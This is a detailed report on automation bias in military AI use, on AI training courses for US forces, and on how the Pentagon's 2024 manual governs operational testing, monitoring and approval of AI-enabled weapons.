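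The method did not help in a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with help from the language model GPT-3.5. People alone scored 52.8% and the AI alone scored 72.9%. With the AI's help, untrained people scored 75.0% and trained people 74.4%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was so much better than the participants that there was less to gain from learning when to ignore it, and its written explanations often included statements of uncertainty, which already warned people to be careful.

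Showing the rules as on-screen recommendations during the task, instead of teaching them beforehand, did not reliably help either. On the traffic-light task, people who took the lessons and also saw the recommendations scored 79.9%, lower than people who only took the lessons. On the academic questions, people who saw recommendations without lessons scored about five points lower than people with no recommendations, though this difference may be due to chance. They also took six seconds longer per question. A crew under time pressure might do better with good preparation than with recommendations added to the display.

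An armed force could build such a course for a target recogniser, but it would need records of ordinary operators doing the task with and without the model, on images with known answers. An operational test could produce these records. The course would cover only failures that appeared in the test data, so it could not warn operators about snow if the data had no snow scenes. It would also help little with failures too scattered to describe. After each retraining of the model, instructors would have to check whether the old weaknesses remained, because a crew that had learned to distrust the previous model in snow might keep ignoring a new one that worked well there.

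### How far the results apply to crews under fire

The students and online volunteers in these experiments face no enemy and no consequences for a wrong answer. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and call for studies with military, police and emergency medical staff. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas an air-defence crew may watch a screen for hours before anything happens. Trained crews also know their work far better than people who have just learned to tell two aircraft apart, which might make them less likely to follow wrong advice.

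Expertise helps, but studies of professionals suggest that it does not remove the problem. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The radiologists were doing their own job on familiar material, although they too knew they were in a study.

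Adding a second person may not help either. *Check the box!* found that crews in a flight simulator were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. The Patriot shootdowns, in which trained soldiers believed false tracks, are consistent with these results.

There is less evidence from military settings. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) followed 62 US military cadets who spent three months working with an adviser in a realistic command-post simulation, 41 with a robot and 21 with a person. Afterwards the cadets faced a hypothetical wartime choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49% of the cadets with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. Most of them changed it again when the adviser then recommended protecting civilians. The robot could still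 influence cadets after months of working with them, but the dilemma had no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether they relied on the robot too much.

The experiments may make people look more careful than they would be in the field. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An operator whose display already labels a vehicle "tank" doesn't make that independent judgement first. The advice in those experiments was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds for weapons, operators may become more likely to miss any given mistake as the systems improve, even though mistakes become rarer.

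Other differences could have the opposite effect. Real operators can learn from debriefings which alarms were false, and fear of killing their own side may make them hesitate. In both drone experiments, people were less willing to reverse a judgement that a site held civilians than one that it held enemies. Combat stress does not always make people defer to the machine, as the Vincennes case shows. The 58% and 67% reversal rates are therefore not a sound basis for predicting what a military crew would do.

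Few of the experiments provide evidence on errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them because participants could revise an answer only when advice appeared. An operator who stops searching a street because the recogniser has marked nothing there could miss a missile launcher or an ambulance, and a test that counted only responses to alarms would not record the mistake.

Experiments on individuals also leave out the organisation's influence. Kahn and colleagues note that a unit's procedures may require its members to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed such procedures would make the same error as one with automation bias, but teaching the operator about AI would not correct it. In a more informative trial, regular crews would use their own equipment and procedures, some would be randomly assigned to lessons on the model's failures,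 and the scenarios would include both false alarms and missed targets. Kahn and colleagues recommend extending their own experiment to non-commissioned officers, other services, and mid- and late-career officers, who may respond differently from cadets in their early twenties.

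## What armed forces teach about AI

In the traffic-light experiment, people worked better with a model after lessons on where it failed. Most military teaching about AI is far more general, and much of it is short courses on chatbots for people in all kinds of jobs. The courses fall into three levels, based on what a person can do afterwards.

| Level | Who takes it | What it covers | What it lets a person do |
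|---|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | Anyone in the force | What a model is and why it can be wrong | Use AI for ordinary tasks and know that its output needs checking |
| Training on one system | Its operators, commanders and maintainers | That system's operating envelope and known failures | Decide whether to follow the system in the conditions at hand |
| Training for testers | Test engineers, test pilots and analysts | Data, statistics and machine learning | Find the limits of the operating envelope and failures nobody has listed |

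A soldier with general AI literacy knows that an image recogniser may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Training on a particular recogniser teaches its operator specific conditions in which it may fail, such as snow. Testers have to find these weaknesses before operators can be taught about them, and a good tester who finds that the training images lacked snow will also ask what else they lacked.

The courses described below are American, as is most of the public record. International students also attend some of these courses. The Australian Army's lesson on the Tornado shootdown is a single case study.

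### General AI literacy

General courses have multiplied since December 2025, when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial AI models such as Google's Gemini. The Pentagon offers all employees free portal training designed to "build confidence in using AI". Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the portal by September 2026, about half a million of them nearly every day. At the start of the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI.

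The Marine Corps has gone further and made a course compulsory. Its May order, *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), gives every active and reserve Marine until 31 December to finish it. Later recruits must take it within a year of finishing entry-level training. The online course lasts about 45 minutes. According to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026), it consists of interview-style segments in which experts discuss policy and military uses. Marines also practise on GenAI.mil or a commercial chatbot.

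The course aims to build awareness rather than technical expertise. Its published description covers "key AI concepts" but does not mention training data or how to recognise a wrong answer. Under the order, Marines should finish with an "intrinsic motivation" to keep experimenting with AI tools, while taking account of risk, so that they can work faster. Marines take the course once, and their training records show that they completed it. The order does not require a test of how they use AI afterwards. Intermediate and advanced courses are due in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

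A course that encourages people to use AI suits a force in which many are reluctant to try it. Major Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said in July 2026 that some Marines "just jump in" while others are very hesitant, and that training is the key to wider use (MeriTalk, *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*). An industry adviser at the same event said the Pentagon was using AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) mostly for paperwork. A Marine who trusts a chatbot too much when drafting a memo can usually read the memo and correct it.

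The same attitude is riskier at a targeting display, where the operator has little time to check anything. A 45-minute course for a whole service will also leave many people with a little background in AI, the group that changed their answers most often after AI advice in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. That is a reason to measure the course's effect before relying on it to prepare weapon crews.

Longer courses give people more reason to doubt a model's output. *AI education enhances workforce productivity* (Smith, 2026) describes a two-day course that Army War College faculty taught for the Pennsylvania National Guard on deciding where AI can responsibly improve planning and staff work. Lieutenant Colonel Kelly Ihme, an instructor at the college, tells beginners that AI tools do not think or reason but are "really, really good predictive math", according to NGAUS's *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force*.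 Ihme then discusses trust, ethics and the need for basic skills in one's own field before teaching people to write prompts. Someone who understands that an answer is a prediction from past data is better able to ask whether that data resembled the present case.

In 2026, 130 students from nearly every branch of the US military and from abroad took an AI elective at the Army's staff college and built agents for the units they were about to join. The U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* compares them to snipers, who must know their weapon thoroughly before taking a shot. Building an agent shows students how a language model goes wrong, but it teaches them much less about a target recogniser, which has different training data and faults. The comparison with a sniper's knowledge of one rifle therefore better fits training on a specific system.

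### A course for imagery analysts

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses pictures from satellites and drones, manages the development of AI for Maven, the Pentagon's computer-vision programme. Its GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT) course has more depth than general AI literacy training, but it covers the agency's whole field rather than one model. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly* reports that the agency started a version for developers in April 2024 and one for users in May.

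The lessons follow the development of a model from requirements through data, models and systems to deployment. Students then join an imaginary red team, a group that looks for weaknesses, and colleagues bring them a model that has caused concern. The exercise has three rounds, each with a plot twist, so students have to revise their judgement as new facts arrive. This makes it closer to the "unbriefed surprises" that the Defense Science Board wanted for Patriot crews than to an online lecture.

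Anna Rubinstein, who led the work as NGA's first chief of responsible AI, had previously directed testing for Maven. She told DefenseScoop that people need to understand where AI will succeed and fail so they know where to look for problems. In 2024 the course was required only in the agency's data and digital innovation directorate. Other staff could take it, and those who worked most directly with AI had priority.

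NGA planned to turn the course into a formal certification and to accredit other organisations to teach it. NGA says it will also ask everyone who takes the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. The pledge clarifies a person's duties, but an analyst who signs it in good faith can still miss a mislabelled vehicle. NGA has long had a more demanding process for people who derive precise coordinates from imagery for guided weapons. It trains and qualifies them in this skill, which examiners can check against a known position. Examiners could check an analyst's use of a recogniser in a similar way, with images whose contents they know.

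### Training on one system

A course on one system starts with its test results and the conditions in which nobody has tested it. The National Academies recommend that test organisations tell users as openly as possible about a system's measured performance, limitations and possible failure modes. They describe how Maven's testers translated technical scores into terms that mattered to users. For the recogniser that looked for missile launchers, "29% precision" would become "five out of seven alarms are harmless lorries".

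Crews then need to practise handling the failures. In a simulator, instructors can make the display show a wrong label or a false track, or hide a real target, while everything else looks normal. They record whether the crew notices, how long that takes and what the crew does next, then replay the scene with the right answer. The simulated errors should be ones the model made in testing, because a crew that has practised only on invented errors may learn to look for the wrong signs.

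Instructors must score how a crew responds to the model's correct advice as well as to its errors. Suppose they put errors into ten of a crew's 40 engagements. If the crew overrides the model every time, it will catch all ten errors but also reject 30 correct answers. A course that counted only the errors caught would give this crew full marks. A crew that meets ten errors in a morning is also on its guard, so some sessions should be long and almost free of errors, like most real watches.

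Live exercises add real weather, radio trouble, fatigue and sensors that behave differently from their simulated versions. Each run costs more, so crews see fewer cases, and instructors can grade the crew's decisions only if they have tracked every vehicle's actual position. Injecting a dangerous error safely is also much harder when the weapons are real. Simulators are better for training crews to handle rare failures, and live exercises can then check that crews are able to apply that training in the field.

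Certification can make this practice a condition for operating the weapon. A certificate can remain valid for years if the machine stays the same, but a trained model may change, so the certificate should name the version on which the operator qualified.

### Retraining people after a model update

Operators can perform worse after an update that improves the model. In the earlier worked example, an operator who was right 80% of the time without the AI reached 85% by following it in clear weather and ignoring it in snow, where it was weak. Suppose developers then retrain the model with many snow scenes, so that it is right 75% of the time in clear weather and 90% in snow.

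| | Old model | New model, old habit | New model, new habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator follows the AI in | Clear weather | Clear weather | Snow |
| AI's own average | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Operator and AI together | 85% | 77.5% | 85% |

The model's average score rises by 7.5 points, but the team's score falls by the same amount, to less than the operator would achieve alone. The display may look the same as before. The operator can recover the loss only by learning that the model is now weak on different cases.

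Refresher courses should be based on regression testing, which the National Academies consider necessary whenever a force retrains a model in an operational environment. Testers run the new version on the cases that the old one handled to see whether anything has become worse. If they also sort the differences by weather, terrain and type of target, they have a list of what crews need to relearn. A short notice may be enough if the update makes no difference under any of these conditions, but an update that reverses the advice for snow calls for another simulator session before the crew uses the weapon.

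Someone has to pass this information from the test team to the crews, which did not happen with Patriot's misclassifications. The National Academies suggest training some testers to work inside operational units, where they could help with tests on site. They also recommend that fielded systems warn users when a model's performance drops unexpectedly. Such a warning would help if the decline showed up in the data the system monitors, but the operator would not learn from it what to do instead.

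### What test pilots learn

The US Air Force Test Pilot School in California offers the most thorough publicly described AI teaching for testers. It trains pilots and engineers to run flight tests and operates the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI has flown. Its year-long courses include a five-week programme called Data-Driven Test, according to Halldale's *Air Force Test Pilot School Launches AI Course*. That programme includes a two-week course, Test of AI and Emerging Technologies, which the school first ran with Stanford University in January 2025.

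The first week covered robotic perception, decision-making algorithms and imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded actions. Air Force Reserve Command's *A New Era in Testing* describes coding exercises with robots that compared AI with traditional control methods. According to Stanford Engineering's *Stanford engineers help prepare Air Force test pilots*, students also attended classes on deep learning, then competed in teams to program the best-performing small mobile robot. In the second part, they visited technology and aircraft companies in Silicon Valley.

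The school has since used other teachers and taught a wider group of people. *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator* (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025) describes a two-week workshop in August 2025 that brought its students together with people from the MQ-9 drone, B-52 bomber and F-35 fighter communities. Edwards Air Force Base's *Air Force Test Pilot School expands collaboration with Air University* reports that in spring 2026 two of the school's staff explained how autonomous systems are tested to mid-career officers preparing for leadership. Those officers may later have to decide whether a test result applies in the place where they want to use a weapon.

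Technical knowledge changes how a tester interprets a result. In Prince's *The AI Test Force*, Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, warned that a machine-learning algorithm given the same task twice may produce two completely different outcomes. The National Academies explain more precisely that most current models do not learn in the field and that a neural network's calculation is itself predictable. Its input, however, varies because of sensor noise, changes in the environment or faulty equipment, and the model may respond unexpectedly to a small variation. A tester who knows this will record the exact input to each trial. If a drone attacks a tank on one pass and ignores it on the next, the tester can then replay both inputs to find out what made the difference.

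Testers also need statistics to know when to stop testing. To be 95% confident that a recogniser is wrong less than 1% of the time in snow, they need 299 independent trials in those conditions without an error. Ten correct results, which might satisfy an operator, are consistent with an error rate of 25%.

### What most testers lack

The Pentagon's test workforce is much larger than the Test Pilot School's classes. The *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report*, published in August 2025 by the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, counts nearly 10,000 people, about 80% of them civilians. Each must earn one of two certificates, depending on their position. The foundational certificate takes 40 hours of online courses, and the practitioner certificate adds 133 hours, some with an instructor. The eight required courses cover buying weapons, systems engineering, and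 planning and running tests, and none of their descriptions mentions AI.

The Pentagon intends certification to cover the basics and wants people to learn specialised subjects through separate credentials, each ending in a project or assessment. Only one of the 17 planned credentials was complete when the report came out. The National Academies had noted in 2023 that AI and autonomous systems were among the first subjects planned. A tester could hold the full certificate without having studied AI. Testers could study it elsewhere, such as through commercial online courses or a webinar like *DTE&A’s Guidance and Tools For Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems* (2025), from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's acquisition staff.

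The one finished credential, a 32-hour course on statistical test design, is useful for testing AI. It teaches people to choose sample sizes and to vary several conditions at once. Suppose testers want to know how snow, darkness and camouflage netting affect a recogniser. There are eight combinations, and testers often save effort by running only four: one with none of the three conditions, and one with each pair. If each condition has a separate effect, those four are enough to estimate all three effects. But a recogniser that fails only when all three occur together would pass every trial. The course teaches testers to weigh this risk when they choose a design. Its description does not mention training data. That data might contain no images of netting in a snowstorm at night, in which case testers who checked it would know to try that combination first.

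Jon Elliott, who led AI testing at the Pentagon's then new AI office, described the same gap in FedScoop's *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*. Driving a lorry 5,000 miles around a track is a reasonable way to find out whether it breaks down, but an autonomous lorry could cover that distance without meeting a new situation. Elliott thought the Pentagon could get people who understood this either by hiring AI specialists and teaching them how it tests weapons, or by teaching its existing testers how neural networks reach their outputs.

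The National Academies expected a curriculum written by people with substantial AI experience to work better than relying mainly on retraining existing test staff. They suggested that the Air Force Test Center be responsible for the core course and that outside research centres run it, because few Air Force organisations had enough expertise. Everyone would study a common core before specialising, and continuing education would follow. The test workforce must already complete 80 hours of continuing education every two years, which could include AI training, although the rule doesn't reserve any hours for it.

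The Air Force also did not know what skills its people had. The National Academies recommended a survey of the whole force, and then three tiers of training, from basic digital skills to expert level. They doubted that the Air Force could build an AI test workforce fast enough to meet demand over the following five years, and advised it to move people who already had the skills into testing and track them throughout their careers. The Pentagon's 2025 report still lists a thorough analysis of gaps in its test workforce as an idea for future consideration.

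### The case for each kind of training

Broad AI literacy courses are practical because they reach people before anyone knows which system they will use. Soldiers change jobs, tools change faster than courses, and officers who never operate a recogniser may buy one or approve its use. A commander who has never heard of training data is unlikely to ask about its source. Broad courses may also reduce algorithm aversion.

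Training on a specific system is more expensive than general training about AI and goes out of date sooner. It needs good test data, instructors who understand the model, and a way to reach crews after each update. A force that buys dozens of AI tools could not give every user a full course on each. But system training gives operators knowledge they can act on about when the system is likely to be wrong, whereas a general warning that AI makes mistakes leaves them guessing.

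The evidence for system training is limited, but it is better than the evidence for broad AI literacy. The traffic-light lessons raised accuracy, but the same method did not help on a second task, and no scores have been published for Hawley's Patriot course. The closest evidence on broad literacy is the comparison of West Point cadets with civilians, which could not separate the effect of the cadets' AI education from other differences between the groups.

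The Pentagon has apparently published no measure of whether any of its AI courses changes how people respond to a model's mistakes. The acquisition university judges its certification courses by how many students finish, how they rate the course, whether they find it relevant to their work and whether they would recommend it. The Army's old Patriot training could have scored well on all four measures. NGA is well placed to test whether its course changes how people respond, because the course was optional for most staff and some got places before others. It could assign the next places by lottery and later have all the applicants analyse the same images, whose contents are known, using a recogniser that is sometimes wrong. It could then compare the applicants who had taken the course with those still waiting.

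## The Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational tests of AI

Instructors can teach a crew where a model fails only if testers have already found the failures. The Pentagon's rules for finding them are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which DOT&E issued on 9 December 2024. The manual covers many kinds of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including secret ones and those the Pentagon buys outside its standard procedures. It lists the evidence that testers must collect but sets no pass marks or minimum number of trials.

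The manual was still in force in July 2026, when the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the Pentagon's rules, showed it with its original date and no amendments. Related rules have changed more. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, the Pentagon replaced its system for setting military requirements in January 2026 and amended its main instruction on buying equipment in April. In June the White House ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, one of the two directives that give the manual its authority.

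### What the manual leaves out

The manual applies mainly to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as a target recogniser does. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types of AI. DOT&E intends to update it once procedures for testing those types have matured.

This large exclusion covers models that learned to fly or manoeuvre by trial and error in a simulator, and language models that summarise intelligence or draft plans. A single drone can use both covered and excluded models, such as a supervised model to find the target and a model trained by reinforcement learning to steer. Testers must consider each model in a system as well as the models' combined effect, but the manual gives them no procedure for the steering model. The manual is also not wholly consistent, because it requires test plans to allow for hallucinations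 (nonsensical or invented output), which occur mainly in the generative models it excludes.

A system the manual excludes still needs an operational test under the Pentagon's general rules and, if it is a weapon, under Directive 3000.09, but its testers have to work out for themselves how to test the AI well. DOT&E had a reasonable case for waiting, since rules based on unproven methods could have given commanders false confidence. But the Pentagon kept adopting the excluded kinds of AI. It opened GenAI.mil to its whole staff a year after the manual came out.

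### Four sets of data

A hypothetical recogniser on an armoured vehicle marks missile launchers in a camera feed, and the crew decides whether to fire. Under the manual, the recogniser's data would fall into four sets, shown here with invented sizes.

| Dataset | Who sees it | Purpose | Contents for this recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, with access for testers | Teach the model | 40,000 labelled images, mostly of clear days |
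| Validation | Developers, with access for testers | Check learning and tune settings | 5,000 images from the same collection |
| Test | Developers and testers | Measure the finished model's abilities and limits | 5,000 images from the same collection |
| Independent test | Testers only | Measure operational performance | 3,000 new images based on war plans, some of them faulty |

Developers and testers share the test dataset so they measure the model the same way. The independent test dataset has no images in common with the others. Testers should base it on existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning. It should include familiar and unfamiliar kinds of scene, as well as some spurious or corrupt images, because cameras in the field sometimes produce them. It may contain synthetic images, and testers should add to it over time.

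Keeping the test images secret matters even if developers never train on them. Suppose developers build 20 versions of the recogniser, each of which is right 90% of the time, and try them all on the same 100 images. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best score will typically be about 95%, through luck alone. Developers who choose that version in good faith will overstate its accuracy by about five percentage points, because it will still be right only about 90% of the time on new images.

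A dataset becomes less independent as testers reuse it. Once they report that the recogniser missed launchers under netting, the developers will work on netting, and the next score on the same images will partly reflect that fix. Testers can slow this loss of independence by describing the failures without handing over the images, but eventually they need new images.

Without the training data, testers cannot confirm that the training and test datasets do not overlap, or tell which conditions are new to the model. The programme manager must therefore give them access to the data and the trained model, and set up a trusted agent to help build and maintain the test datasets. Testers also help write this access into the contract. A contractor may regard its data and models as its most valuable property, and the Pentagon has less leverage once it has signed.

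The test strategy must also include short documents called data cards and model cards. A data card describes where a dataset came from, who labelled it and how. A model card gives the model's intended uses, its limitations and its results in various conditions. An instructor teaching crews about the recogniser could start with the model card if it reported results in snow separately from those in clear weather.

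### Whether the test data match the war

Test data that developers have never seen may still not represent the conditions the force will face. Operational testers must define in advance what would make a test adequate, and the manual suggests two kinds of measure. One compares the test data with the training data to show how much of the test is new to the model. The other compares the test data with the environment where the force will operate, including whether conditions occur in the same combinations in both.

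Suppose planners expect to use the recogniser in a northern winter:

| Conditions | Expected share of the campaign | Share of the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, by day | 50% | 80% |
| Clear, at night | 20% | 15% |
| Snow, by day | 20% | 5% |
| Snow, at night | 10% | 0% |

A simple way to score the match is to add up the smaller figure in each row, which gives 50 + 15 + 5 + 0 = 70%. A perfect match would score 100%. The zero matters more than the total, because no number of clear-day images can show how the recogniser performs in a snowstorm at night. Checking for snow and darkness separately would miss this gap, since the test data contain some of each.

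The manual has no formula or threshold for deciding whether a dataset matches the planned war well, so testers choose their own. They also depend on a forecast of the campaign, and if it is wrong, a dataset that closely matches the plan may be a poor match for the actual war.

### Testing the model alone

Testers may begin by running the recogniser as software, without the vehicle. They measure its accuracy, precision and recall, and consider whether repeated training runs on the same data produce different models. The manual gives combinatorial, differential and fuzz testing as examples of up-to-date methods.

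Combinatorial testing checks how conditions interact without running every combination. If ten conditions, such as snow, darkness, netting and dust, can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Six well-chosen trials are enough to include every combination of any two conditions, and 13 are enough for any three. A recogniser that fails only when snow, darkness and netting occur together would meet that combination at least once in the 13 trials. But if it fails there only half the time, a single trial has an even chance of missing the fault. The method finds failures efficiently but cannot measure how often they happen.

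Differential testing compares similar programs and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Engineers could run the original recogniser and the compressed version for the vehicle's computer on 10,000 unlabelled images. If the two disagree on 120, an analyst needs to examine only those, and nobody has to label the other 9,880. However, this method cannot reveal mistakes that the two versions share. If neither was trained on images of snow, both may identify a snow-covered launcher as a hut.

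In fuzz testing, software generates random and unexpected inputs. For the recogniser, these might be a black frame, half an image or a picture with a future date. The camera feed might also freeze, so that the display keeps marking a launcher that drove away a minute ago. Fuzz testing is good at exposing crashes and badly handled inputs like these, but it is much less likely to show that the recogniser confuses launchers with a new model of lorry, because random noise rarely looks like a lorry.

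Live fire testing, a separate branch, evaluates a system's survivability and lethality. For AI, it must include attempts to deceive the model or corrupt its data. Random trials cannot replace these attempts, because an enemy will look for inputs that make the model fail.

### Testing the model inside the weapon

The manual's steps for testing a model alone are optional, but those for testing it inside the weapon are compulsory. Testers must install the recogniser on the hardware the force plans to use, or in a suitable simulation, and check whether compressing or converting the model has changed its behaviour. They must also work out what could happen after each kind of error, such as the crew's own side losing a base because the recogniser missed a launcher, or a lorry driver being killed because of a false alarm.

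Small losses build up when several models work in sequence. Suppose one model detects 90% of launchers, another correctly identifies 90% of those, and a tracker keeps 90% of the identified launchers in view until the crew can fire. If their failures are independent, the weapon succeeds with about 73% of launchers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If darkness causes all three models to fail on the same launchers, the average success rate could be higher, but the weapon could be nearly useless at night. Testers cannot tell from the three separate scores whether the failures are independent.

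Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to stage on a range, so the manual relies on live, virtual and constructive testing, which mixes real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. A real crew could drive a real vehicle across a range while a computer added 40 lorries and one launcher to its camera feed, and nobody would die if the crew fired at a lorry. Testers must first validate the simulation, particularly how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings, because a recogniser that works in computer-generated snow may still fail in real snow.

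### Testing the crew with the model

Before 2003 the Army never tested whether Patriot operators could catch the computer's errors. Under the manual, testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected operating envelope, and whether they can react to surprises in time. Testers choose how to measure these abilities.

To measure how well an operator predicts the recogniser's failures, testers could pause the display just before the recogniser labels a vehicle and ask the operator whether the label will be right. Testers should count how many of the recogniser's failures the operator foresaw, and how many times the operator predicted a failure that did not happen. The percentage of correct predictions would be misleading, because if the recogniser is right in 90 scenes out of 100, an operator who always answers "yes" scores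 90% without knowing anything about the recogniser.

Reaction time would become critical if the Army changed the vehicle so that it fired unless the crew stopped it. Testers could insert false labels without warning and time the operators' responses. Suppose half the operators cancel the attack within five seconds and nine in ten within 12. If the vehicle fires ten seconds after marking a target, at least one operator in ten will be too late. More training might help, but a longer delay before firing would help more reliably.

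A weaker criterion in the manual requires testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", as if more confidence were better. In the experiments on AI advice, people with high trust in the AI accepted more of its wrong answers, so testers need to compare a crew's confidence with the recogniser's reliability in each set of conditions.

### How many trials are enough

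The manual calls for scientific rigour and robust statistics but leaves the number of trials to test planners, who base it partly on the risks to the mission. Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If a recogniser fails in a fraction *p* of cases and trials are independent, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit, testers need enough trials that a recogniser exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure.

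With a limit of 5%, testers need 59 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of no failures is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, compared with 5.1% for 58 trials, which is just too high. With a limit of 1%, they need 299 trials. If one failure occurs, they need considerably more trials to support the same claim, and they should decide before the test whether to allow for one.

| Failure rate is below | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
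|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A perfect run in a short test is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it is hard for even a good system to achieve. A recogniser that fails 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, so nearly half of such recognisers would fail a test designed to catch ones that fail five times as often.

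The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. Three hundred frames from one video of one launcher are closer to a single trial than to 300, because whatever causes the model to make an error in one frame will probably cause the same error in the next.

The result also applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose the recogniser passes 299 trials in clear weather, and a tenth of the campaign will take place in snow. Testers have no information about snow, so the failure rate there could be as high as 100%. For the whole campaign, they could claim only that the failure rate is below 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. To support the 1% limit separately in all eight combinations of snow, darkness and netting, they would need 8 × 299 = 2,392 trials without a failure. For all 1,024 combinations of ten conditions, they would need 306,176 trials.

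A model update resets the count to zero, because the 299 successes came from the old version. Testers can rerun stored images overnight, and the manual calls for as much automation as possible, but they cannot repeat hundreds of live firings as cheaply. If differential testing shows that the old and new versions agree on almost all inputs, a smaller retest may be reasonable. That decision would rest on a judgement about how similar the versions are, and the original 95% confidence would not apply to the new version.

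### Cheaper trials and better measures

The Pentagon could afford more trials if each one cost less. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposes adapting test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which pose different risks to human life from crewed ones. An uncrewed aircraft that crashes on an empty range costs money but does not kill a pilot. Testers who can accept some crashes can explore difficult conditions earlier and learn more from each flight. CNAS accepts that the failure of a large system can still be costly. Its proposal is most convincing for unarmed systems on empty ranges, because a loaded weapon or a test near people can endanger lives even without a pilot aboard.

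CNAS also wants testers to narrow the gap between technical scores and performance in the field by revising their measures repeatedly, as AI companies do. Testers of the recogniser might begin with recall and later add false alarms per hour. But a programme under pressure may drop the measures on which it does badly. Testers could guard against this by fixing a few mission measures beforehand, such as how many launchers the crew strikes in time and how many harmless vehicles it hits. They could then revise the technical measures freely without changing the definition of success.

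### Monitoring after fielding

The manual extends operational testing into a system's time in service. The programme manager must set criteria in advance for when new tests are needed. Testers must make it possible to promptly detect data drift, meaning distribution shift that develops during use. They must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode.

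Software on the vehicle could compare each week's images with the training data. If 5% of the training images contained snow and 40% of last week's did, it would send an alert. Nobody would have to label the new images with the right answers. However, an alert does not prove that the recogniser is failing, because it may still work well in snow. The recogniser can also fail without triggering an alert. If the enemy begins disguising launchers as an ordinary type of lorry, for example, the monitoring software might not detect anything unusual in the images. To find such failures, people have to check a sample of the recogniser's answers against what was really there, including scenes in which it marked nothing.

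Sensible triggers for retesting this recogniser would include any retraining, a new camera, a move to another region, and a fall in precision below a stated figure. The manual leaves the choice of triggers to the programme manager, who may be under pressure to deliver on time and within budget. DOT&E reviews and approves plans for programmes on its oversight list, while other programmes depend more on their own service's test organisations. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff sharply in 2025.

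The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The GAO was comparing the projects with a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not with the testing manual, and some projects were at an early stage. Even so, under the manual, the test strategy should include a monitoring plan from the start.

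Officials told the GAO that more access to expertise would help them. The Pentagon division that helps educate staff about the 2021 guidelines could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to fix the understaffing and clarify who oversees this work, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

### Directive 3000.09

The manual covers how testers collect evidence. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also covers who may approve an autonomous weapon. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon can complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or request further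 operator input.

The imagined recogniser does not need this approval because the crew selects each target, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous. If the Army later let the vehicle find and fire at launchers on its own, the vehicle would need both reviews. Some autonomous weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised weapons that intercept missiles aimed at a base. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Exempt weapons must still go through realistic developmental and operational tests, whether or not DOT&E oversees them.

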